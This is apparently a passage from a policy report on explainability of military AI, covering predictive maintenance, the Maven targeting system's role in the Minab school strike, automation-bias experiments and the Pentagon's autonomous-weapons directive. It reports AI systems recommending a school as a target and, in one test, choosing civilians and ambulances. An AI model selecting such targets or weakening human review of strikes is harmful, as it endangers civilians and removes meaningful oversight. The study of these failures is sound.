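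A mechanic who acts on all 65 alerts will remove 49 good parts, but one who has seen several false alarms in a row may start ignoring alerts and miss some of the 16 correct ones. An explanation can help if it tells the mechanic what to check. For instance, Shapley values might show that an alert rests mostly on one vibration sensor. The mechanic can make sure the sensor is not loose, then look for metal particles in the oil, before deciding whether to remove the gearbox. As with the law school questions in the previous section, the explanation helps because the person can test it against other information.

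No explanation helps with the four missed failures, because there is no alert to explain. Routine inspection has to catch them.

Lowering the threshold for an alert would catch some of the missed failures but cause more false alarms. In the table below, the middle row shows the model above, and the other rows show illustrative settings of the same model. A needless removal costs $5,000. The last two columns give the total cost of needless removals and missed failures, first for a part whose failure in use costs an extra $20,000, then for one whose failure costs an extra $500,000.

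| Threshold | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Missed failures | Total at $20,000 a failure | Total at $500,000 a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 10 | 8 | $210,000 | $4,050,000 |
| Middle | 16 | 49 | 4 | $325,000 | $2,245,000 |
| Low | 19 | 147 | 1 | $755,000 | $1,235,000 |

For the cheap failure the high threshold costs least, and for the expensive one the low threshold does. The general rule follows from comparing the two mistakes. If *p* is the chance that the part will fail, *c* the cost of removing a good part and *L* the extra cost of a failure in use, removing the part pays when

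$$pL > (1-p)c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

This gives a threshold of 20% for the $20,000 failure and about 1% for the $500,000 one. At 1%, mechanics would be right to remove a part even though 99 in 100 such parts were sound.

The calculation assumes that a spare is available. When none is, as with the KC-135, removing a good part can ground an aircraft, and *c* is far more than $5,000. The calculation also assumes that mechanics will keep responding to alerts that are nearly always wrong, but the crew in the Navy's first trial stopped doing so. A one-hour inspection affects the result more than either threshold does, because it lets the mechanic dismiss many false alarms without removing anything. The service should decide how much risk to accept for each part, but if a supplier has hidden the threshold in its software, the service may not know that anyone has made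 that decision.

### Which maintenance tasks suit an opaque model

Opaque models are easier to accept in maintenance because engineers can check their predictions without knowing how they work. Besides inspecting suspect parts, engineers can usually see within months whether parts the model passed as healthy keep working or fail. The same kinds of part wear out repeatedly across a fleet, so errors recur and engineers can count them. A service can also run a new model alongside the old inspection schedule, without acting on its predictions, and compare the two before anyone relies on the model.

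These advantages are weakest for the failures that matter most, because those are rare. If a fleet has had only three failures of a certain gearbox, a model that catches half of such failures still has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three and appearing perfect. Engineers can create faults on purpose, as the Navy did with its compressors, but a fault in a laboratory may not sound like the same fault in a submarine at sea.

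Bad records do more damage because they can corrupt both the model and the count of its errors. The F-35 fighter's logistics software, ALIS (now ODIN), keeps an electronic history of parts. In 2020 GAO found that many of these histories were wrong or missing, so the software sometimes marked an aircraft as unfit to fly when mechanics knew it was safe. Some squadron leaders flew anyway. A year earlier, GAO had found that the Pentagon lacked complete records of the F-35 parts it had bought, where they were and what they cost. A model trained on such data could treat missing records as signs of wear.

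In *Application of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning to Operations Research*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, McKenzie, Abel and colleagues (2025) warn that models trained on data from ordinary operations may not capture cause and effect. If one base replaces a pump at the first sign of noise and another waits, a model may learn the bases' habits rather than the pumps' condition, even from well-kept records. An explanation that named the base as a main reason for an alert would expose the problem at once, whereas counting the model's correct and incorrect predictions might take years to reveal it.

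The risk of relying on a model also depends on whether it adds work to the existing schedule or removes it. When alerts lead only to extra inspections, a false alarm wastes effort, and the old checks still catch some of what the model misses. Mechanics lose that protection when they postpone or skip a check because of a forecast. Yet cutting routine work brings large savings. An Army transport company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a year by adjusting tasks such as oil changes on its trucks, where a delay is rarely fatal. The Navy put its savings from adjusting maintenance intervals on H-1 helicopter components at $100 million over five years, but those components include main rotor gearboxes, whose failure can kill everyone aboard.

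Airworthiness rules, which set the conditions an aircraft must meet to fly, exist partly to stop that kind of saving from going too far. Engineers set inspection intervals and maximum lives for critical parts, and a squadron cannot ignore these limits just because software predicts that a part is sound. Officials told GAO that units must not skip safety-critical checks, and that anyone who lengthens an interval must be sure of the analysis. An engineer can use a wear curve and a stress calculation to show why a longer interval is safe, but an opaque model offers only its past results as evidence, and for a rare failure those may cover just three cases.

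Rudin recommends interpretable models for structured data. Raw vibration data does not fit that description, but the few indicators that software extracts from it could. A military service could use a neural network to extract the indicators and a short set of rules to decide when to raise an alert. Mechanics would still have to trust the indicators, but each one would be easier to test against a part on the bench than a single assessment of the whole machine.

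### Contractors' control of technical data

A model can also be opaque to the military because a company owns the information needed to check it. To work out why software flagged a pump, an engineer must know what each sensor measures, which readings the designer considers normal and how the pump tends to fail. MeriTalk reports that US law gives the Pentagon unlimited use of the data it needs to operate and maintain equipment, but excludes detailed manufacturing and process data. The Pentagon and its contractors often disagree about what a contract covers.

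F-35 maintainers at one location told GAO they had too little technical information to understand the aircraft fully or troubleshoot common problems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They often had to ask contractors for help with tasks they were otherwise qualified to do. Even a short decision tree would help them little if its branches referred to fault codes that only the manufacturer could interpret.

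The Pentagon is partly responsible for its missing technical data. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) found that programme staff do not always plan for the data rights they need, and that the Pentagon struggles to fully review the data it receives. The problem persists on the F-35. Janes reports that the share of time the jets could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025. The Pentagon has a $13.7 billion plan to improve their readiness by 2030, but the plan does not address the missing technical data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*.

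A contractor may also have a financial interest in what its software predicts. The repair company StandardAero supplies forecasting tools for five types of Air Force engine, including the T56, which powers C-130 transports. It also won a ten-year contract worth up to $342.2 million to maintain T56 engines, according to Airforce Technology's *StandardAero wins USAF predictive maintenance deal for F100-220 engines*. These two roles are not evidence that its forecasts are biased, and a firm that repairs an engine knows a lot about how it fails. But they give the Air Force an extra reason to want forecasts that its own engineers can check.

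Congress is considering "right to repair" provisions that would give the military more of this data. Lawmakers dropped such provisions from the 2026 defence bill after heavy lobbying by industry. Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee added a stronger version to the 2027 bill in June 2026. Under future contracts, the Pentagon would by default get government-purpose rights to the technical data, software and software documentation it receives. These rights let it use the material and share it with other companies for government work, but not for commercial use. A contractor that wanted tighter limits would have to list each item and show that private money paid for its development.

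Mike Rogers, the committee's Republican chairman, objected that companies would have to choose between protecting their intellectual property and working with the Pentagon. He expected many to leave and the rest to charge more. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the committee, replied that the Pentagon would pay a fair price, and that GAO had looked for a case in which the government compromised a contractor's intellectual property and found none. Both could be right about price, since a contractor who has to hand over more data will probably ask for more money upfront. The Pentagon would have to weigh that higher initial price against years of paying the same contractor for repairs it could have done itself.

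The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the full Senate had not voted on its own version by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027, both bills expire and the work starts again under Democratic committee leaders. Both versions contain right-to-repair provisions, but House Armed Services Committee Chair Rogers doubts that major reforms will survive, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

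Even the House version would leave gaps for predictive maintenance. It covers what a contractor delivers, so a company that kept its model on its own servers and sent the military only alerts might not have to provide anything that would help explain them. The Pentagon would have to ask for the model, its training data or a right to test it in the contract. The new default would also apply only to future contracts. For the F-35, the House committee wants the Pentagon to identify the critical technical data rights and estimate the cost of buying them, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Approves $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA With ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

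## The Maven targeting system and the Minab school strike

Maven is the Pentagon's main software for assessing targets. It brings images, intercepted signals and database entries together on one screen and recommends targets. A mechanic can open a gearbox to check an alert, but an officer who doubts a target in another country has to judge it from these sources, sometimes within minutes.

### From labelling drone video to recommending targets

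Project Maven began in 2017 with the narrower job of labelling what appeared in drone video. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, Congress funded the team within two months, and that December the team sent its first product to the Middle East, an algorithm for recognising objects in footage from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. A week into combat trials, the algorithm correctly identified people, vehicles and types of building about 80% of the time. An error at that stage meant a wrong label on video that an analyst could also see.

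By 2020 the software was suggesting targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise that summer at an Army base in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite pictures and picked out a decommissioned tank, but soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps still had to confirm the choice. When they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

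*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines the corps' work. Without Maven, staff had to collect data, seek permission and match weapons to targets by hand, and could make mistakes at each step. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeats the CSET report's main comparison, in which 20 soldiers using Maven handled a workload that had taken more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The eventual goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Not all of those decisions would be strikes, and if 20 soldiers shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

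The software company Palantir supplies the current version, the Maven Smart System, under a $1.3 billion contract. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that it classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. Claude, Anthropic's language model, ranks the targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Military Times also cites Pentagon data showing that Maven recognised objects with roughly 60% accuracy. This figure doesn't establish that the software has got worse since 2017, because the images and conditions may have been quite different.

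Maven combines image classifiers, a language model, databases and ordinary software. A saliency map could show which part of a picture led a classifier to label an object as a truck, but it would not explain why Claude ranked one site above another. A rule requiring Maven to be explainable would have to specify which of these outputs it covered.

### What is known about the Minab strike

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The Washington Post, quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). One of those targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran.

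The fullest account is a Bloomberg reconstruction, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more in March, and a UN mission later counted 157.

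The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall separating the school from the compound to between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website. An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility. Maven received the site with this old classification and recommended it as a target for the first day.

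The officials blame several failures. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to check targets. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, relied too much on Maven and, for reasons that are unclear, expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Defense Secretary Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the school. Their review was customary but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts.

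These are anonymous accounts of an unpublished inquiry, and they do not show how much any one failure contributed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. Former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that humans were to blame for giving Maven outdated data. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A human may well have approved the strike, but that would not show what the person saw or how much of it they checked.

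Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies. Such checks were therefore possible, although that does not mean Palantir had a duty to provide them earlier.

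Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

The Pentagon has published no findings. It opened its investigation in March, and the officials told Bloomberg in September that the work had been nearly complete for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. The report had not appeared by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). More than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon in March whether AI identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human verified it.

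Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission also concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The duty to verify applies whether a person or a program proposes the target. The United States denies the mission's claims, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

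### How much time a reviewer has

A day has 1,440 minutes, so one team reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would have about 1.4 minutes for each. With more teams, each would have longer per target, but not all of them can work around the clock, and a target usually has to pass several reviewers. The table shows how much the time per target depends on these factors.

| Arrangement | Minutes for each target |
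|---|---|
| One team, working for 24 hours | 1.4 |
| 20 teams, all working for 24 hours without a break | 28.8 |
| 20 teams in two 12-hour shifts, ten at a time | 14.4 |
| 20 teams without a break, split equally between five stages of review | 5.8 at each stage |
| 20 teams without a break, starting three days before the deadline | 86.4 |

The real figure for Iran is unknown because the Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed the targets or when they started. Staff chose many targets before the strikes began, so the average for a single day may understate the time they had. But the investigators told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

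Software that does the clerical work could give analysts more time to check recent images of the site. But commanders can also use the time saved to attack more targets, and the order for a huge opening assault encouraged this. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI may produce targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues instead that human judgment remained central to targeting in Iran, and rejects the idea that AI has removed people from the loop.

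A long target list is a problem even if every target on it is lawful. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor in Jerusalem, argue that AI weakens this restraint. One remedy they discuss is to presume an AI-assisted strike unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky presents the argument as theoretical and says it is unknown whether armies without such software would destroy less.

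### Whether an explanation would have exposed the old record

In 1.4 minutes, a reviewer can look at a saliency map or read a few lines of text, but can hardly test either. With 29 minutes, the reviewer could compare old and new satellite images, search for the site's name online and call an analyst. Even then, an explanation of the model's output might point the reviewer to the wrong thing.

Suppose a model ranks a site highly because a database lists it as a naval headquarters of the Revolutionary Guard. Shapley values would attribute the ranking mostly to that listing, and a written explanation would call the site an important naval headquarters. Both explanations would be faithful to the model without revealing that the headquarters had become a school. A legal justification drafted from the same listing would repeat the error more persuasively.

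The reviewer would learn more from the listing's origin and date. A line on the screen, readable in seconds, could give the source of the classification, the date someone last compared it with an image, and the date of the newest image available. If the last comparison was ten years old, the reviewer would have a reason to open the newest image. This applies traceability to the data behind a single target, without requiring anyone to understand the model.

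A recent date can also be misleading, because a clerk could renew an entry without looking at the site. The analyst's 2019 note was in a separate system, so a date in the main database would have shown only that the entry was old, not that someone had already found it doubtful. Showing that doubt would have required connecting the two systems. Targeting experts have also suggested an automatic check against public sources such as Google Maps, according to NDTV. This might have worked at Minab, since the school operated openly, but an enemy could enter false information in such sources to protect a real base.

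Software that flags old data also has to be selective. Twenty teams working for 24 hours have 28,800 minutes in total. If the software flags 50 of the 1,000 targets and the teams spend ten minutes on each of the others, they have 19,300 minutes left, or nearly six and a half hours for each flagged target. If it flags 500, they have about 48 minutes for each. The flags help much less if most of the database is out of date, and in that case a shorter target list would protect civilians more than better software would.

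Accurate records would not prevent every error. In November 2026 Vals AI, which tests AI models, reported that models had chosen civilians, ambulances and a school in Iran as military targets, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026). Explaining why a model chose a target matters more when the error comes from the model itself than when it comes from inaccurate records.

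They also matter for proportionality, the legal rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* argues that this advantage changes with the wider strategy and takes human judgment to assess. Germany holds that it cannot be calculated in the abstract. A commander who relies on Maven's ranking without knowing how it measured importance may be adopting a judgment that commanders are legally expected to make themselves. This is a good argument for explaining the ranking or having people do it, but it applies only once someone has established that the building's database entry is correct.

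### Experiments on automation bias

The officials who claim that staff relied too heavily on Maven are in effect alleging automation bias. Armed forces have made deadly errors by trusting machines too much or too little. In 2003, errors by the Patriot missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people, in units that defaulted to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By one account, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

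Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on roughly 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a plane whose features were partly or wholly hidden.

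After each answer, most participants got advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it, according to the description. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep or change their answer. Participants in a control condition got no advice and could not change their answers.

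The researchers also scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and past use of it. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after advice from the AI.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

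People with a little background in AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

The AI's advice was right about half the time, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The curve therefore shows how much people relied on the AI, and only part of that reliance was bias. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that led to the right answer rose with AI background, from around 50% to nearly 70%. This supports the idea that knowledge helps people choose when to follow the advice. But the results for the highest scores are based on few people, since only 25 participants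 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Soldiers may behave differently. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. To look for bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the answer.

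| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong, after adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch although the AI was right, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. They were also much better at the task. The civilians did barely better than chance during practice, so they had more reason to take advice. The difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, trust in AI and other traits. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they knew the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference among the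 civilians.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The figures in the last row probably exaggerate this difference. The AI was right in about half the rounds, so if cadets rejected good advice in 44% of all rounds, they rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who usually got the answer right themselves. The count seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The researchers accept that keeping an answer can reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

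The Israeli experiment in *Black Box Warfare* found no automation bias, which adds to the evidence that soldiers do not simply follow a machine's recommendations. But its participants were student cadets who had seconds to classify a drawing and little reason to fear being wrong. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A targeting system that has been right for months may therefore get less scrutiny than a system in an experiment that is wrong half the time.

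The aircraft test measured whether people followed bad advice, but it could not measure the other form of automation bias, which is failing to act because the system gave no warning. In the officials' account of Minab, staff made this second kind of error when they expected Maven to flag stale intelligence and no flag appeared. Training staff to question Maven's recommendations would not be enough to prevent this, because they would also need to know which checks the software does not perform.

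Excessive reliance can also begin with commanders. If their procedures tell staff to accept a system's output more readily than its accuracy justifies, staff who do so are following orders. Kahn and colleagues think early reports about Israel's use of the targeting system Lavender in Gaza may have missed this. Those reports described operators with only seconds to approve each target, but later reporting suggested that the main issue was how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept.

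### The targeting doctrine revised in April 2026

The American military's targeting doctrine allows for people to play a smaller part in starting attacks. The Joint Staff revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. The document is unclassified, but the public can read only the 2018 edition, so most of what is known about the new one comes from a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished.

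A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from people starting actions to people monitoring AI that starts them. According to the chapter, the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter presents this as a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon.

The change would matter most when a reviewer runs out of time. When a person has to start each strike, a target that nobody has reviewed is not attacked. If AI started the strikes and a person monitored them, each strike would go ahead unless the person stepped in, so failing to notice a problem would have the same result as approving the attack. At 1,000 targets a day, one monitor would face a new strike every 86 seconds.

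The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting also cautions that automation does not replace human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The Joint Staff acknowledges that AI-enhanced decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not provide them. The doctrine does include new material on limiting civilian harm, although Hegseth had by then dismantled most of the teams that specialised in this.

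The Joint Staff also expects AI to improve targeting data, for example by checking whether several sources agree. Such checks are useful if the sources are independent. If two systems took a building's classification from the same old database, they would agree even if it was wrong.

Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, military leaders similarly distinguish AI that supports the process of finding and attacking targets from AI that controls it. The distinction is clear when a person examines each recommendation and can reject it, but less clear when a person approves a long list that software has already ranked. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target, what information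 they opened and how often they rejected one would be better evidence of human control than the fact that someone approved every strike.

Commanders also need staff who can judge the system itself. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends that the Pentagon's AI office pay for data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region. Before a war began, such a team could find out how old the target database was, while there was still time to correct it.

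On the day the doctrine became known, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to support battle management and targeting. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. Earlier that month, a presidential memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. That policy requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

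## How Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. It dates from 2012, and the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. US policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), although some news reports have described a ban. The directive sets conditions for the weapons' design, testing and use, and requires senior officials to approve some of them.

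### Which weapons need senior approval

A programme manager first determines which category a weapon belongs to. For example, an armed drone might circle over an area looking for tanks. The drone is semi-autonomous if it attacks only a single tank or a particular formation that an operator has selected. If the operator launches it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a "specific target group". An autonomous weapon is also operator-supervised if an operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

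Directive 3000.09 allows a semi-autonomous drone to find, track and rank targets by itself, as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. An opaque image classifier could therefore identify every target the operator chooses from.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior approval. Neither do some autonomous ones, mostly defensive weapons that fire only at equipment. The table shows how the rules apply to simple examples.

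| Example | How the directive treats it | Senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that picks out incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | Operator-supervised defence against equipment | No |
| Jammer that picks out enemy drones and cuts their radio links | Autonomous, but non-lethal and used only against equipment | No |
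| Gun that fires at people approaching a base while a guard can stop it | Operator-supervised, but its targets are people | Yes |
| Drone that searches for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Unarmed drone that looks for targets | Outside the directive | No |

A drone with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs approval even if its unit expects to use only the semi-autonomous mode. Commanders must get approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

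Three officials must all approve the weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must all approve it. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, and this includes prototypes, so a service should not be able to skip the second approval by calling a drone it sends into combat an experiment.

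Any of these four officials may ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive neither defines urgent need nor limits how long a waiver lasts. Only the senior review can be waived this way, so the weapon still needs testing and a legal review. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that since the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, giving its reasons, the weapon concerned and the expected duration. They propose that the Pentagon also be required to report any waiver that lasts longer than expected.

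### What the officials check

Before development, the officials look at the design and plans. The tank drone must be able to complete its attacks within the time and area its operator intended and, if it cannot, break off or request further instructions. The design and planned use must account for the risk to anyone and anything that is not a target. The programme also needs a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

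Before a weapon is fielded, the officials want evidence that it works as planned. The tests must be realistic and allow for an enemy who adapts. For the tank drone, testers might set out decoys, jam its radio and drive tractors through the search area. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the system does that nobody designed or expected. The programme has to show that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves, that its operators have suitable training, and that lawyers have finished their review.

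The directive sets no numerical threshold for failures. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so they need not be as rare as possible. A drone that hit one tractor for every hundred tanks might be acceptable in an empty desert but not among farms. The officials have to judge what is acceptable for each weapon.

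They also check that someone will watch for changes in the drone's surroundings, data and use that could make it fail. Later changes to the system need further testing, and a new version needs new senior approval if its algorithms differ too much for the old approval to cover it. It is hard to judge how much an opaque model has changed. Retraining can change millions of weights without altering the program's structure, and nobody can tell from the weights whether the drone will now treat tractors differently. Rerunning the old tests on the new version is the practical way to find out.

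Most of these checks concern what the weapon does and when it fails, which fits Wood's view that predictability is enough for many weapons.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Under the directive's best-known requirement, a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who order its use and those who operate it. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. Human judgment means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, though they need not control it manually.

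Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. A commander might study recent images of the search area, check that no friendly forces there have the same model of tank as the enemy, and launch a drone to find and attack enemy tanks for one hour. That could count as appropriate judgment even though nobody sees a tank before the drone attacks it. The directive does not always require a human on the loop either, since officials may approve a weapon that nobody supervises after launch.

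The flexibility makes some sense, because a ship's crew may have seconds to respond to a missile, and waiting for someone to approve every shot could get them killed. But the standard varies with the weapon, the place and the type of war, so outsiders have little to measure a decision against. The officials who approve a weapon also decide what level of human judgment is appropriate for it.

### What must be explainable

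The directive requires explainability, but not an explanation of each output. Weapons must use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that fits the possible consequences of an unintended attack. An engineer might satisfy this clause by explaining how the team collected pictures of tanks and trained and tested a drone's network, without knowing why the drone attacked one vehicle and not the one beside it. The directive does not define "relevant personnel", so it is unclear whether the operator has to be able to explain anything.

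AI in weapons must also follow the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. Under one of these, traceability, relevant personnel should have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how its developers built it and how it operates, and methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit.

Neither of the checklists the senior officials use contains the word "explainable". The officials check that a weapon's AI is consistent with the ethical principles, so they consider explainability mainly as part of traceability, which is less strictly worded. An official could more easily justify rejecting an opaque classifier because it failed a test than because nobody could explain it.

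For operators, the directive concentrates on the interface, which must be "readily understandable to trained operators" and show the system's status, which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. With this information, a drone operator knows what the drone is doing and how to stop it, but not why it has classified a vehicle as a tank.

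Decision support falls largely outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons. The directive covers the software in a missile that picks out possible targets, but generally not a separate program that sends recommendations to a headquarters, as Maven does. If Maven had needed a similar review, officials would have had to check that someone was watching for changes in the world that could make it fail, such as a naval building becoming a school.

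### The order to revise the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The new version must be consistent with the memorandum's policy that AI systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The table gives the memorandum's definitions of these properties in plain words, with an example of how testers might check each one in the tank drone.

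| Property | Definition | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required under given conditions | Count how often it attacks only tanks |
| Robust | Keeps performing in varied conditions, including ones it was not meant for | Repeat the count in fog, under jamming and on unfamiliar ground |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour towards chosen objectives | Set it to avoid any tank near a hospital, then see whether it does |
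| Controllable | People can monitor what it does and correct it | Call it back in mid-flight |

The memorandum contains no form of the words "explain", "trace" or "transparent". The existing requirements still apply, however, because the 2023 directive remains in force until the Pentagon replaces it, and the memorandum does not forbid the Pentagon from keeping the clause on explainable technologies. Some traceability may be necessary in practice, because people can hardly monitor and correct a system over months without records of what it did.

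A revised directive without explainability would still comply with the memorandum. Officials who wanted to leave explainability out could cite the memorandum's instruction to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also requires agencies to prioritise research on its four properties, so anyone who wanted to repeat DARPA's programme on explanations would probably have to present it as a way of achieving one of them.

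There is a good argument for doing so, because robustness is harder to test than reliability. Testers can measure reliability by counting successes in known conditions, but robustness includes conditions the designers did not plan for, and no one can test all of those. If an explanation showed that the drone recognised tanks by the tracks they leave in sand, engineers could foresee that it might miss tanks on a paved road without testing it there. Boothby worries about systems that give right answers for the wrong reasons, and test scores alone may not reveal this problem.

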